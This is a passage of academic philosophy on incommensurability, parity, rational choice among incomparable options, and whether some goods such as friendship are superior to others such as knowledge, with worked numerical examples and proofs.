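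One could give the same account in terms of vagueness. Each ranking would then be an acceptable way of making "better" precise, and it would be almost determinate that each population is better than the one before. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis of such arguments. Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer incommensurability because they accept the fitting-attitude analysis, but they don't claim to have refuted the vagueness account.

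Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Degrees of Incommensurability and the Sequence Argument*, think degrees of commensurability improve on Parfit's imprecise equality but avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only with major theoretical drawbacks. One reason is that another argument of the same type reaches that conclusion from weaker and more compelling assumptions. So degrees of commensurability may describe hard comparisons well without solving the puzzle that prompted them.

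### Chang on persistent parity

Chang accepts that breaks in the continuum must persist. She agrees that persistence is implausible for parity in general, as the effect of a high salary on a choice of career suggests, but thinks it is plausible where the continuum argument needs it.

Chang begins with the idea that a large increase in quantity can always compensate for a slight loss of quality, by which she means that the increase can make the new world "not worse and still comparable". If a baker runs out of vanilla and adds orange essence instead, the cake may be on a par with the usual one, and Chang would say that the orange has compensated for the vanilla. This is weaker than overall compensation, because she would count the loss as compensated even if the two worlds remained on a par forever.

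She explains how parity could persist by comparing values to a city with different neighbourhoods. Soho and the Upper West Side are different ways of being a good place to live, and an extra coffee bar on the Upper West Side doesn't make it better than Soho. Similarly, a world with extremely many people on modest incomes may belong to one neighbourhood of social well-being, and a world with vast numbers of people living at subsistence to another. If the two neighbourhoods are on a par, every world in one is on a par with every world in the other. Adding a googol of people at subsistence leaves the second world in its neighbourhood, so it is still on a par with the first.

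Chang calls such neighbourhoods quantity swampers and gives pain as another example. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture or seventy years of slightly milder torture would leave someone a shell of a person. She holds that the two are on a par in painfulness, and that more years wouldn't change this, because either experience would already have ruined any chance of a normal life.

Swamping seems to have implausible consequences. Chang concludes that a world of a billion people at subsistence is on a par with one that has a hundred thousand more people at the same level, although she grants that the extra lives add value. But a world that gains something of value and loses nothing would seem to be better. Elsewhere in the same chapter, she treats a world with more people at the same quality of life as plainly better.

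Rabinowicz's model does not entail this result. As long as w stays below 1, (0, 1,000,000) is better than (0, 1,000) on every permissible ranking, even if neither is better than (10, 10). So people who accept persistent incommensurability can still hold that each addition of knowledge improves a world without friendship.

### Whether incommensurability does any work

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the whole discussion started from a mistake. Parfit assumed that if we can always improve a population by adding people and slightly reducing well-being, then repeating this must eventually lead to lives barely worth living. But a quantity can keep falling without reaching a given level. If well-being falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, halving its distance from 50 each time, it never reaches 50, let alone 1. The continuum argument is therefore invalid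 as Parfit stated it.

Broome's alternative involves no incommensurability. Let x be a world's units of friendship and y its units of knowledge. Suppose that a world with more than 2 units of friendship is better than (10, 10) exactly when (x − 2) × y exceeds 80, and that no amount of knowledge makes a world with 2 units of friendship or fewer better. A world with 6 units of friendship then needs more than 20 units of knowledge, one with 3 needs more than 80, and one with 2.1 needs more than 800. The boundary between the worlds that are better than (10, 10) and the rest approaches 2 units of friendship without reaching it, so that level is an asymptote. Every pair of these worlds could still be comparable, as part of a complete ranking.

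Some philosophers avoid the invalidity by assuming a finite series of slight reductions that leads all the way down, each of which a large enough increase in numbers could outweigh. Broome replies that if there is an asymptote, one of the steps must cross it, and no increase in numbers can outweigh that step. He thinks people confuse two claims. One is that for any population there is *some* reduction, perhaps a tiny one, that greater numbers could outweigh. The other is that there is a fixed size of reduction that greater numbers could outweigh in every population. Only the first is compatible with an asymptote, and Broome doubts that we can tell the two apart by intuition.

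He is right about the logic, but the discomfort may not go away as easily as he hopes. If a hundred small steps lead from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must still accept that at some step no increase in numbers can make up for a slight loss in quality of life. Hájek and Rabinowicz can at least say that the next population is almost better.

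Broome's main point about persistence, which does not depend on how we feel about that step, is that two options can be persistently incommensurable only where there is an asymptote. Without one, enough of the growing good would carry the world across the boundary and make it better. So the asymptote explains why no gain is ever enough, and it would explain this equally well if every pair of worlds were comparable. Someone who believes that no amount of knowledge could make a friendless world better than (10, 10) has to defend a claim about where that boundary runs.

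## Choosing when neither option is better

Suppose that people can either keep (10, 10) or give up every friendship and move to (0, 20), and that the two worlds are incommensurable. They can't avoid choosing, because putting off the decision amounts to keeping (10, 10). But since neither world is better, it is unclear what could justify either choice.

### Choosing the best, or nothing worse

*Optimization* is the rule that we may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither world meets this condition, so under this rule people have no justified choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if incommensurability is common, fewer choices can be justified. Optimization rules out keeping the friendships as much as giving them up, so it doesn't favour the world people already have.

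Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. His weaker rule, *maximization*, lets us choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. People may therefore choose either world, but the rule still excludes some options. If friendship has a weight between 1/3 and 2/3, for example, every permissible ranking puts (0, 14) below (10, 10), so nobody may choose (0, 14) when (10, 10) is available.

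In *Reason and Justice*, a 2016 lecture, Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without finding the best option. Sound reasoning may end with an option that is merely not worse than the others. Joseph Raz similarly thinks that choosing either of two incommensurable options is justified if we have good reasons for each.

Ruth Chang rejects Sen's rule. She holds that a choice is rational because of some positive relation between the options, a view she calls comparativism. Parity is such a relation, so if the two worlds are on a par, people may choose either. If the worlds are incomparable, nothing makes either choice objectively rational. Hsieh argues that even comparativists can accept that some choices between incomparable options are justified. This disagreement has limited relevance here because Chang's view, like optimization, gives people no special reason to keep (10,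 10).

The other explanations of hard comparisons have different consequences for choice. If it is vague which world is better, it may also be indeterminate which one people are justified in choosing. If one world is better but nobody can tell which, people may not know enough to justify their choice.

Boot thinks maximization makes these choices look too easy. In his example, a health service can treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half have a serious form of a disease and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to a year in full health. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the first group meets the greater need, but treating the second does more good because it adds 1,000 of these years instead of 500. Boot argues that reason alone can't supply the weights for an impartial decision.

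Maximization allows the health service to treat either group, but the patients it turns away could fairly reply that the opposite decision would have been no worse. Boot seems right that such a decision lacks a full justification, but that doesn't make it wrong, since the service has to treat somebody. People who lose their friendships in the move to (0, 20) could make the same complaint, and so could people who miss out on the knowledge if everyone stays at (10, 10).

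### A series of permissible swaps

A more serious problem for maximization is that a series of permissible choices can leave a person worse off. Suppose someone has chosen a musical career over a legal one, and two further offers come later:

1. She can switch to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. It is neither better nor worse than her musical career, so she may accept, and she does.
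2. She can switch to a musical career slightly worse than her original one. It is neither better nor worse than her legal career, so she may accept again, and she does.

She is now a musician again, but with a worse career than she had at the start. If she can pay a small fee to get her original career back, paying seems reasonable because that career is better. She then ends up where she began, minus the fee, and the offers can start again.

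Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* gives an example with smaller stakes. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can't rank a trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, against a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. She may swap Churchill for Florida, and then Florida for the same Churchill trip at five kronor more. But choosing the more expensive Churchill trip over the same trip at the original price would plainly be a mistake. The problem arises because incommensurability is not transitive. Both Churchill trips are incommensurable with Florida, but the cheaper Churchill trip is better than the more expensive one.

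People could lose whole goods in this way. If we add liberty to the example, the world starts at (10, 10, 10) for friendship, knowledge and liberty, in that order. Suppose three rankings are permissible. One counts every unit equally, one counts knowledge double, and one counts liberty double.

| World | All goods equal | Knowledge double | Liberty double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
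| (0, 16, 10) | 26 | 42 | 36 |
| (0, 0, 19) | 19 | 19 | 38 |

Suppose people start with ten units each of friendship, knowledge and liberty. They first give up all their friendship for six more units of knowledge. The three rankings differ on which world is better, so the two worlds are incommensurable and people may accept the swap. They then give up all their knowledge for nine more units of liberty, and the rankings differ again. People end up with 19 units of liberty and no friendship or knowledge, which is worse than where they started on all three rankings. This can happen because each swap is an improvement on one ranking, but no ranking counts both swaps as improvements.

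The decline can continue. From (0, 0, 19), people may move to (0, 10, 5), which is better if knowledge counts double, and then to (0, 0, 11), which is better if liberty counts double. They now have only liberty, and less of it than at (0, 0, 19). By continuing like this, they could reach a world that is worth almost nothing without ever choosing an option worse than the one they had. This doesn't support line 4, because the series of bad exchanges ruins the world, not the loss of friendship as such. But it gives people a reason to worry about incommensurability.

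### Reasons to stay with a choice

Hsieh replies that whatever makes a career worth choosing also counts against constantly switching. A successful career requires years of commitment, so someone who keeps switching hardly has a career. Her attitudes may also change once she has chosen. A musician who has come to care deeply about music may no longer see the attractions of law as she did before.

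This explains well why the musician should refuse the first offer. It applies to friendship too, since nobody can have a close friend only every other week. But it is less helpful when the swaps are generations apart. People who grow up at (0, 16, 10) have no friendships to be committed to, and they may enjoy a century of learning before anyone offers them more liberty.

John Broome argues that someone who chooses law over music also chooses law over any less successful musical career. If she is later offered such a career, she has already decided against it and should stay in law. She may change her mind, but only if she repudiates her earlier choice. She might then end up worse off than she could have been. Broome doesn't regard that as irrational in itself, but endorsing both decisions at the same time would be puzzling.

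In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) denies that deciding to do something creates a reason to do it. Otherwise, a person could make an unjustified act obligatory just by deciding on it. An intention does require her to carry it out or repudiate it, but she can repudiate it without a reason. Broome's view therefore explains what is wrong with endorsing the whole series, but people could still go through the series by moving from (10, 10, 10) to (0, 16, 10), sincerely repudiating that choice, and then moving to (0, 0, 19).

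Chang thinks we can create reasons by committing ourselves to something. She calls these *will-based* reasons and distinguishes them from *given* reasons, which come from the facts. When a career in music is on a par with another career, the given reasons don't settle which to choose. A person can then commit herself to music, which gives her a reason to stay with it if she faces the same choice again.

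This partly answers Broome's worry about unjustified acts. Will-based reasons matter only when given reasons can no longer guide us, so a commitment can't make a clearly worse option right. Chang's view also protects us more than Broome's, because someone who has made a commitment has a reason to resist the next offer. But that person has to make the commitment first, and it is hard to see how it could bind people born after her death. A society that never committed itself to friendship has no will-based reason to refuse the first swap.

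### Taking the sugar

Risk makes it harder to say what we may choose. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a puzzle about options that pass the small-improvement test, and he calls the improvement "mild sweetening". Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, apply his puzzle to someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar for either career doesn't give her a preference. She has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

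| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | lawyer | poet |
| Sweetened | poet, with $1 more | lawyer, with $1 more |

Hare argues that she should take the sweetened gamble because it gives her the same chance of each career as the plain one, plus a dollar either way. This relies on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that we should prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes we prefer. The principle is very plausible when only money is at stake. For example, a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. It pays less on tails, but it offers even chances of $4 and $2 instead of $3 and $1. Bader (2017) argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* that we should use the principle even when some outcomes are not comparable.

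To argue that she need not prefer the sweetened gamble, we can take each side of the coin separately. On heads, she would be choosing between being a poet with an extra dollar and being a lawyer. On tails, she would be choosing between being a lawyer with an extra dollar and being a poet. She has no preference in either case, so she already knows that once the coin lands, she won't prefer what the sweetened gamble gives her to what the other gamble would have given her. It seems odd to insist that she prefer the sweetened gamble now, when all she lacks is information that would leave her without a preference.

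Francis and Gustafsson reply that we should not always adopt attitudes we know we will have later. Suppose one gamble pays a lawyer an extra dollar on heads and another pays her an extra dollar on tails. She knows that she will prefer one gamble to the other once the coin lands, but before the toss she should be indifferent between them.

They also consider each thing she cares about separately. Suppose law pays $50,000 more than poetry. On heads, the plain gamble pays $49,999 more than the sweetened one, and on tails the sweetened gamble pays $50,001 more. Both gambles give her the same chance of fulfilment. So the sweetened gamble is slightly better for her finances and no worse for her fulfilment, even though she has no exchange rate between money and fulfilment.

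The main argument shows that someone who flips a coin to choose between law and poetry should not care which side leads to which career. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a dreadful job that is worse than both law and poetry in every way she cares about.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | law | poetry | dreadful job |
| Second | dreadful job | poetry | law |
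| Third | poetry | dreadful job | law |
| Fourth | poetry | law | dreadful job |

Each gamble after the first is made by taking the previous one and swapping the states in which she gets the dreadful job and a career that is better in every way. The states are equally likely, so she should be indifferent at each step, and therefore also between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give her the dreadful job in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She should then be indifferent between law in state 1 with poetry in state 2, and the reverse.

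If we exchange the two careers in the plain gamble and then add a dollar to each, we get the sweetened gamble. The exchange makes no difference to her, and the dollar is an improvement, so she should prefer the sweetened gamble. A critic could deny that she should be indifferent at each step in the table. But that would mean rejecting ordinary reasoning about chances even where one outcome is better in every way, which counts heavily against the objection.

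The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus about the puzzle. *Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody 2022) shows that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints, so every solution must give up at least one. The case for taking the sugar still seems stronger, because the argument against it depends on a principle about deferring to our better-informed selves, and that principle fails in simple cases.

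Francis and Gustafsson also cast doubt on the earlier argument about Ann and Ben, which assumed that a lottery can't be better if none of its outcomes is. In their example, one job pays $160,000 and has 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days of holiday or one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is worse than the first job on both counts. A person could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the other jobs.

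### Stopping a gradual loss

If people could choose among (10, 10, 10), (0, 16, 10) and (0, 0, 19) at once, maximization would rule out (0, 0, 19), because (10, 10, 10) is better. Maximization fails to prevent the decline only because the offers come one at a time, and (10, 10, 10) is no longer available when (0, 0, 19) is offered.

People could prevent the decline by refusing any option that is worse than one they could have kept earlier. This rule would let them move to (0, 16, 10) but not from there to (0, 0, 19). Or they could choose one permissible ranking and stick to it. If they count knowledge double, they will accept the first swap and refuse the second. If they count liberty double, they will refuse the first. Andersson and Herlitz point out that incommensurability leaves room for criteria of this sort, such as how well an option fits our previous choices.

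If people had foreseen both offers, they would have had good reason to plan not to accept both, and either policy would help them keep to that plan. This is a reply to the objection that a world people can no longer have is irrelevant to what they should do now. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a similar puzzle about holidays to argue that a person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. The solution suggests that the relation between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is less simple than theorists usually assume.

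These policies limit how much people can lose through a series of choices, but they don't follow from incommensurability, so people need other reasons to adopt them. They also don't require anyone to keep their friendships. If (10, 10) and (0, 20) are incommensurable, people may either keep their friendships or give them up for the extra knowledge.

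## Whether enough of one good outranks any amount of another

Some philosophers think that certain goods rank so high that no amount of a lesser good equals them. If friendship ranks this far above knowledge, no amount of knowledge makes up for losing every friendship, so line 3 of the original argument is literally true. The friendless world would always be worse, and people should not give up every friendship for more knowledge. But line 2 would not be the reason line 3 is true, because the two worlds would not be incommensurable.

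### Higher and lower goods

*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) traces the idea that enough of one good outranks any amount of another back at least to Francis Hutcheson. In a treatise he finished in 1738, Hutcheson wrote that a short exercise of virtue is "of incomparably greater value than the most lasting sensual pleasure". He used "incomparably" loosely, to mean "far". John Stuart Mill later applied the idea to kinds of pleasure. He argued that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. In 1907 Franz Brentano suggested that one class of goods might increase forever without exceeding a given finite good. W. D. Ross thought in 1930 that virtue begins at a higher point on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches.

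James Griffin distinguished trumping, in which any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, from *discontinuity*, in which *enough* of one good outranks any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also used "discontinuity" for a related case, in which any amount of the first good outranks any *further* amount of the second once we have enough of the second. Griffin thought discontinuity more plausible than trumping. He suggested that fifty years of life with good relationships, great beauty and some accomplishment outrank any number of years barely worth living.

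Parfit gives a similar example in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He imagines choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, another hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, an endless life that is always barely worth living. Nothing bad would happen in the Drab Eternity, but its only good things would be muzak and potatoes. He thinks every day of it would be worth living, but that no amount of this value would be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy. He therefore rejects the argument that the Drab Eternity must be better in the end because each of its endless days adds the same small value.

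J. M. E. McTaggart had taken the opposite view in 1927 (Nebel 2022, *Totalism without Repugnance*). He compared a million years full of knowledge, virtue and love with the life of an oyster-like creature with hardly any consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and predicted that many people would find this repugnant.

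### Strong and weak superiority

Griffin's two versions now have more exact names. Suppose that A and B are goods of which more is always better.

- A is *strongly superior* to B if any amount of A is better than any amount of B.
- A is *weakly superior* to B if some sufficient amount of A is better than any amount of B.

Strong superiority entails weak superiority. Both conflict with the *Archimedean property* of value, which holds when, for any amount of A, some amount of B is at least as good. The name comes from a property of numbers, that adding any positive number to itself enough times will eventually match or exceed any other number. Many goods seem to have the Archimedean property. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's example, someone prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would presumably change her mind if she could have enough extra days in Copenhagen.

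If friendship is strongly superior to knowledge, then (1, 0) is better than (0, 1,000,000). If it is only weakly superior, (1, 0) might be worse than (0, 50), but some larger amount of friendship, perhaps 4 units, would be better than any amount of knowledge. In both cases, no world without friendship is as good as (10, 10), which has more than 4 units of friendship and some knowledge.

These definitions compare amounts of friendship alone with amounts of knowledge alone, but most worlds have some of each. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz deal with such mixtures in an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities*, by comparing improvements from a given starting point. For a starving person, any improvement in nourishment may be better than any change in entertainment, but for a well-fed person it may be the other way round. Similarly, someone may think that nothing could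 make up for a life without friends, and still lose touch with an acquaintance to become a doctor.

Superiority may also hold within a life but not between populations, or the reverse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that enough trivial pleasure might outweigh finer pleasures within one life, even if no number of lives with only trivial pleasures could add as much value to the world as one life with finer ones. So someone who agrees with Parfit about the Century of Ecstasy needs a further reason to rank whole worlds the same way.

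### Slight steps

Parfit noticed a difficulty for this view. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a finite series like this is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the series is weakly superior to the next one. They assume that "at least as good as" is transitive and that it is complete, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.

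To see why, suppose that 100 hours of Mozart are better than any number of hours of muzak, and compare them with Haydn. There are two possibilities:

- No number of hours of Haydn is at least as good as 100 hours of Mozart. Then Mozart is weakly superior to Haydn.
- Some number of hours of Haydn, perhaps 150, is at least as good as 100 hours of Mozart. Then 150 hours of Haydn are also better than any number of hours of muzak, so Haydn is weakly superior to muzak.

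In the first case, Mozart and Haydn are the neighbours we wanted. In the second, we can repeat the argument with Haydn and the next composer. Since the series is finite, we eventually find a composer who is weakly superior to the next. If the steps are all slight, enough of that composer's music is better than any amount of music that is barely less good.

Strong superiority doesn't have to appear between neighbours in this way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before, so the good's total value approaches a limit but never reaches it.

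| Good | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of the first good is worth 5, and no amount of the third is worth more than 4, so the first is strongly superior to the third. But three units of the second good are better than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are better than one of the second, so neither the first good nor the second is strongly superior to the next. Each is weakly superior to the next, as the proof requires, because two units of it are worth more than any amount of the next good.

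In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what to conclude from their result. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, reports that Arrhenius treats it as an argument against superior goods, at least wherever we can construct a series of slight steps. Rabinowicz is willing to accept that one good can be weakly superior to another and yet only marginally better.

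If some options are incommensurable, "at least as good as" is not complete and the proof fails. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz then prove a weaker result, that if no amount of the last good is *better* than some amount of the first, the same is true of two neighbours somewhere in the series. Knutsson (2016), in a survey of the debate, thinks this is easier to accept. The neighbours may be persistently incommensurable, so enough of one need not be better than any amount of the other.

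### The collapse of weak superiority

Griffin wanted to accept discontinuity without trumping. On this view, enough beauty outranks any amount of simple pleasure, but a little beauty might be worth less than a lot of simple pleasure. He also denied that this had to be because simple pleasure adds less and less value as it accumulates. He thought that simple pleasure, "even remaining constant" in the value it adds, might never outrank anything above a certain level.

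Jensen argues that Griffin can't have both. The proof assumes Independence, a condition that must hold if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Under Independence, one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first in any whole leaves that whole at least as good as it was. Given this condition, Jensen proves that any good weakly superior to another is also strongly superior to it.

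Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that half of this condition is enough. *Weak Independence* requires only that if one thing is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first in any whole leaves the whole at least as good. For example, if a trip to Rome is at least as good as a trip to Oslo, replacing Oslo with Rome leaves a year of travel at least as good, whatever other trips it includes.

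Cato also assumes that "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. The proof supposes that A is weakly but not strongly superior to B, and derives a contradiction:

1. Because A is weakly superior to B, there is a number m such that m units of A are better than any number of units of B.
2. Because A is not strongly superior to B, one unit of A fails to be better than some number of units of B. Call this number k. By completeness, k units of B are at least as good as one unit of A.
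3. Take two units of A and replace one of them by k units of B. By Weak Independence, the resulting mixture is at least as good as two units of A.
4. Replace the other unit of A by k more units of B. By Weak Independence, 2k units of B are at least as good as the mixture. By transitivity, they are also at least as good as two units of A.
5. Now take three units of A. Replace two of them by 2k units of B, which step 4 allows, and then replace the third by k units of B. So 3k units of B are at least as good as three units of A.
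6. Continuing in this way, we find that m × k units of B are at least as good as m units of A. This contradicts step 1.

Suppose that 100 units of knowledge are at least as good as one unit of friendship. Then 400 units of knowledge are at least as good as four units of friendship, so four units of friendship can't be better than every amount of knowledge.

The proof makes the series from Mozart to muzak more troubling. Cato infers that if the first good in a series is even weakly superior to the last, some good in the series is *strongly* superior to the next. One hour of some composer's music would then be better than any number of hours of slightly worse music, which is very hard to believe.

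It also creates a problem for anyone who thinks friendship outranks knowledge. An awkward friendship like the one with Chang's butcher is surely not better than every possible amount of knowledge. If so, friendship is not strongly superior to knowledge. People who still think friendship is weakly superior must reject Weak Independence, completeness or transitivity. Cato suggests either replacing Weak Independence with a condition that the new whole is merely *not worse*, or giving up completeness.

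Rejecting Weak Independence is less drastic than it may sound. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention that a knife may be more useful than a fork, but someone who already has a knife would gain more from a fork than from a second knife. A knife is valuable as a means, but G. E. Moore argued that the value of things good in themselves can also depend on what accompanies them. Similarly, 100 units of knowledge might make up for losing one friend in a world where people know little, but not in one where they already know almost everything.

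### How much better a superior good has to be

Jensen shows that if Griffin's discontinuity holds without trumping, and we can represent the ranking by ordinary numbers, then the value of the lesser good must have an upper limit. If m units of A are better than any amount of B, the value of those m units is a limit that B's value never reaches. But this limit can be only slightly higher than the value B already has.

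Suppose that n units of B are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and that one unit of A is worth 1.01. One unit of B is then worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and seven are worth about 0.992. No number of units of B is worth as much as 1, so one unit of A is better than any number of units of B, which makes A strongly superior to B. Yet seven units of B are worth about 98 percent as much as one unit of A. This percentage makes sense only if we can measure how much better one thing is than another, which superiority doesn't rule out.

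Jensen points out that a good can be weakly superior to one that is better unit for unit. A third good, C, might be worth 0.4 per unit no matter how many units there are. One unit of B, worth 0.5, is then better than one unit of C, but three units of C are worth 1.2, which is more than any amount of B.

The same arithmetic can apply to the world with two goods. Suppose that (10, 10) is worth 1.01, that a friendless world with 10 units of knowledge is worth 0.5, and that every further 10 units of knowledge halve the difference between that world's value and 1. No amount of knowledge makes a friendless world as good as (10, 10), so line 3 is true even if it means that the whole is always worse. But (0, 70) is worth about 0.992, or 98 percent as much as (10, 10). Line 4 is false because it implies that (0, 70) is worth next to nothing. The gap could be much larger with other numbers, but it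 would then result from the choice of numbers, which a defender of line 4 would have to justify.

A *lexical order* makes the gap unlimited. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In the version Nebel describes, the value of a life has an important part and a trivial part. A life that is better in the important part is better overall, and the trivial part matters only if the important parts are equal. If we rank worlds this way and put friendship before knowledge, even (0.01, 0) is better than (0, 1,000,000), because no amount of knowledge is worth any fraction of a unit of friendship.

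Values in a lexical order can still be added up. Knutsson gives an example with two kinds of harm, the first of which is always worse. One situation contains two harms of the first kind and four of the second, written (−2, −4). Another contains one harm of the first kind and five of the second, written (−1, −5). The first situation is worse because −2 is lower than −1. Adding the two situations together gives (−3, −9).

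A lexical order can rank a higher chance of the superior good above a lower one. If that good were instead given infinite value, a one-in-a-million chance of it and a one-in-two chance would both have infinite expected value. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note, this would make the two chances equally good.

A lexical order is the kind of superiority that comes closest to supporting line 4. If friendship comes first, the smallest amount of it is better than all the knowledge in a friendless world. But the friendless world would still have value, just as each day of the Drab Eternity is worth living although the Century of Ecstasy is better.

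A lexical order can also put only one good first. If that good is friendship, (10.01, 0) is better than (10, 10), so an extra hundredth of a unit of friendship more than makes up for losing all knowledge. This makes the loss of the lower-ranked good trivial, so someone who thinks that losing *either* good would be a disaster needs a different explanation, perhaps that each good depends on the other.

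### Whether there are superior goods

The main reason to believe in superior goods is that examples like the Century of Ecstasy are persuasive. Many philosophers react the same way to evils. Knutsson finds it plausible that some forms of torture are worse than any amount of mild discomfort, and lists several others who agree. According to Parfit, Cardinal Newman held an extreme version of this view, that the least sin was worse than extreme agony for all mankind.

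Critics reply that we are bad at judging huge amounts. Perhaps we prefer the Century of Ecstasy because we picture the Drab Eternity as a few dull decades. Broome, Alastair Norcross and Alex Voorhoeve have raised doubts of this kind. Parfit later answered that we don't have to imagine a vast number of people to understand the belief that no number would be enough. That is true, but people can understand a belief and still hold it only because they underestimate large numbers.

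It is also hard to explain how one good could come to be superior to another. If the reason is that each further amount of the lesser good adds less value, we need to know why it does. Nebel doubts that pleasure has diminishing value for the one who feels it. A human might get bored, but an oyster-like creature without boredom or memory should enjoy the second half of its life as much as the first. Jensen and Nebel both find diminishing value even less plausible when we add people to a population. Jensen sees no reason why one of two equally happy people should count for more than the other. Nebel adds that diminishing value would make the value of helping someone here depend on how many people already live on distant planets.

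If the value of the lesser good doesn't diminish, a lexical order is the natural alternative, but it seems too strict. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority in his theory of justice, yet he wrote that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct". Jensen objects that a lexical order would still make a vast population better than a smaller, flourishing one if everyone in the vast population had a trace of one important good.

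Nebel answers that important goods may not come in tiny amounts. The relevant good might be a sufficiently autonomous or meaningful life, which a person either has or doesn't. This answer is reasonable for autonomy but fits friendship less well. Friendships range from lifelong devotion to pleasantries with the butcher, and it would be odd if a tiny difference in closeness decided whether a life had the good at all.

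Parfit was torn about a view he called Perfectionism, on which the loss of one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if it brings great net benefits to the people affected. He found this plausible if the loss is Mozart's music, but not if the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero* and people could relieve serious hardship by giving it up for an even worse one. He wrote that the view seemed "at times, crazy", but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

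An argument by Arrhenius, which Jensen discusses, makes the problem with slight differences especially clear. We can restate it with music. Suppose that ten hours of Mozart are better than any number of hours of Haydn, and compare three collections:

- ten hours of Mozart
- ten hours of Mozart and a thousand hours of muzak
- 1,010 hours of Haydn

The second collection is better than the first because it adds something of value. To get from the second to the third, we replace ten hours of Mozart with Haydn, a slight loss per hour, and a thousand hours of muzak with Haydn, a large gain per hour. If a thousand hours is not enough, we can choose a larger number. It seems that the Haydn must eventually be better than the mixture, and therefore better than the Mozart, which contradicts the assumption.

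Jensen replies that the argument implicitly relies on Independence. Someone who believes that no amount of Haydn makes up for ten hours of Mozart will insist, without contradiction, that the mixture is better than the Haydn. But Jensen grants that this is hard to believe when the two composers are so close, because the value of extra hours of Haydn would have to fall extremely fast. The argument therefore counts strongly against superiority between very similar goods, but much less against superiority between very different ones.

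Defenders of superiority can also question whether the steps in a series are all slight. Henrik Andersson, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, observes that small changes sometimes have large effects on value, as when a pinch of cilantro ruins a good dinner for some people. Two neighbouring experiences might be similar in intensity but different in kind. Griffin's example was a life spent looking at paintings. We first take away the Rembrandts and Vermeers and add five years, then take away the rest of the Dutch school and add five more, and so on. At the end, the person has only what Griffin called the kicks of kitsch. She has lost the appreciation of beauty somewhere along the way, even if no one can say when. Mozaffar Qizilbash, in the same collection, argues that the border between beauty and kitsch is vague, which would explain why no particular step seems decisive.

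Erik Carlson's defence, which Knutsson quotes, seems the most promising. Carlson suggests that a life of very high quality needs all or most of several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. Adding more of the same can always improve a life that has only one or two of these goods, but it can never make it a life of very high quality. That requires adding a good of a new kind, which Carlson denies is a slight step. If he is right, the critics have no series of slight steps from a poor life to an excellent one, and assuming one would beg the question.

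This account fits friendship and knowledge much better than it fits Mozart and Haydn. It would explain why no amount of knowledge makes a friendless life one of the best. But Carlson thinks that a life with just one or two of these goods might have moderately high welfare, and a life that lacks only friendship has more than that.

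## Whether the other goods keep their worth without the missing one

Comfortable seats can't make up for a missing engine because they lose most of their worth in a car that can't move, not because engines outrank seats. Knowledge might depend on friendship in a similar way. A good is *essential* if the other goods add little or nothing to the value of the whole without it. If two goods are both essential, losing either leaves the whole with little or no value, which a lexical order doesn't allow.

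### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, which John Hicks introduced in 1932, to measure how easily one good can replace another. Suppose a world keeps losing a little friendship and gaining just enough knowledge to stay as good as it was. As friendship becomes scarcer, each further loss usually takes more knowledge to make up for. The amount needed grows slowly if the elasticity is high, but soon becomes enormous if it is low.

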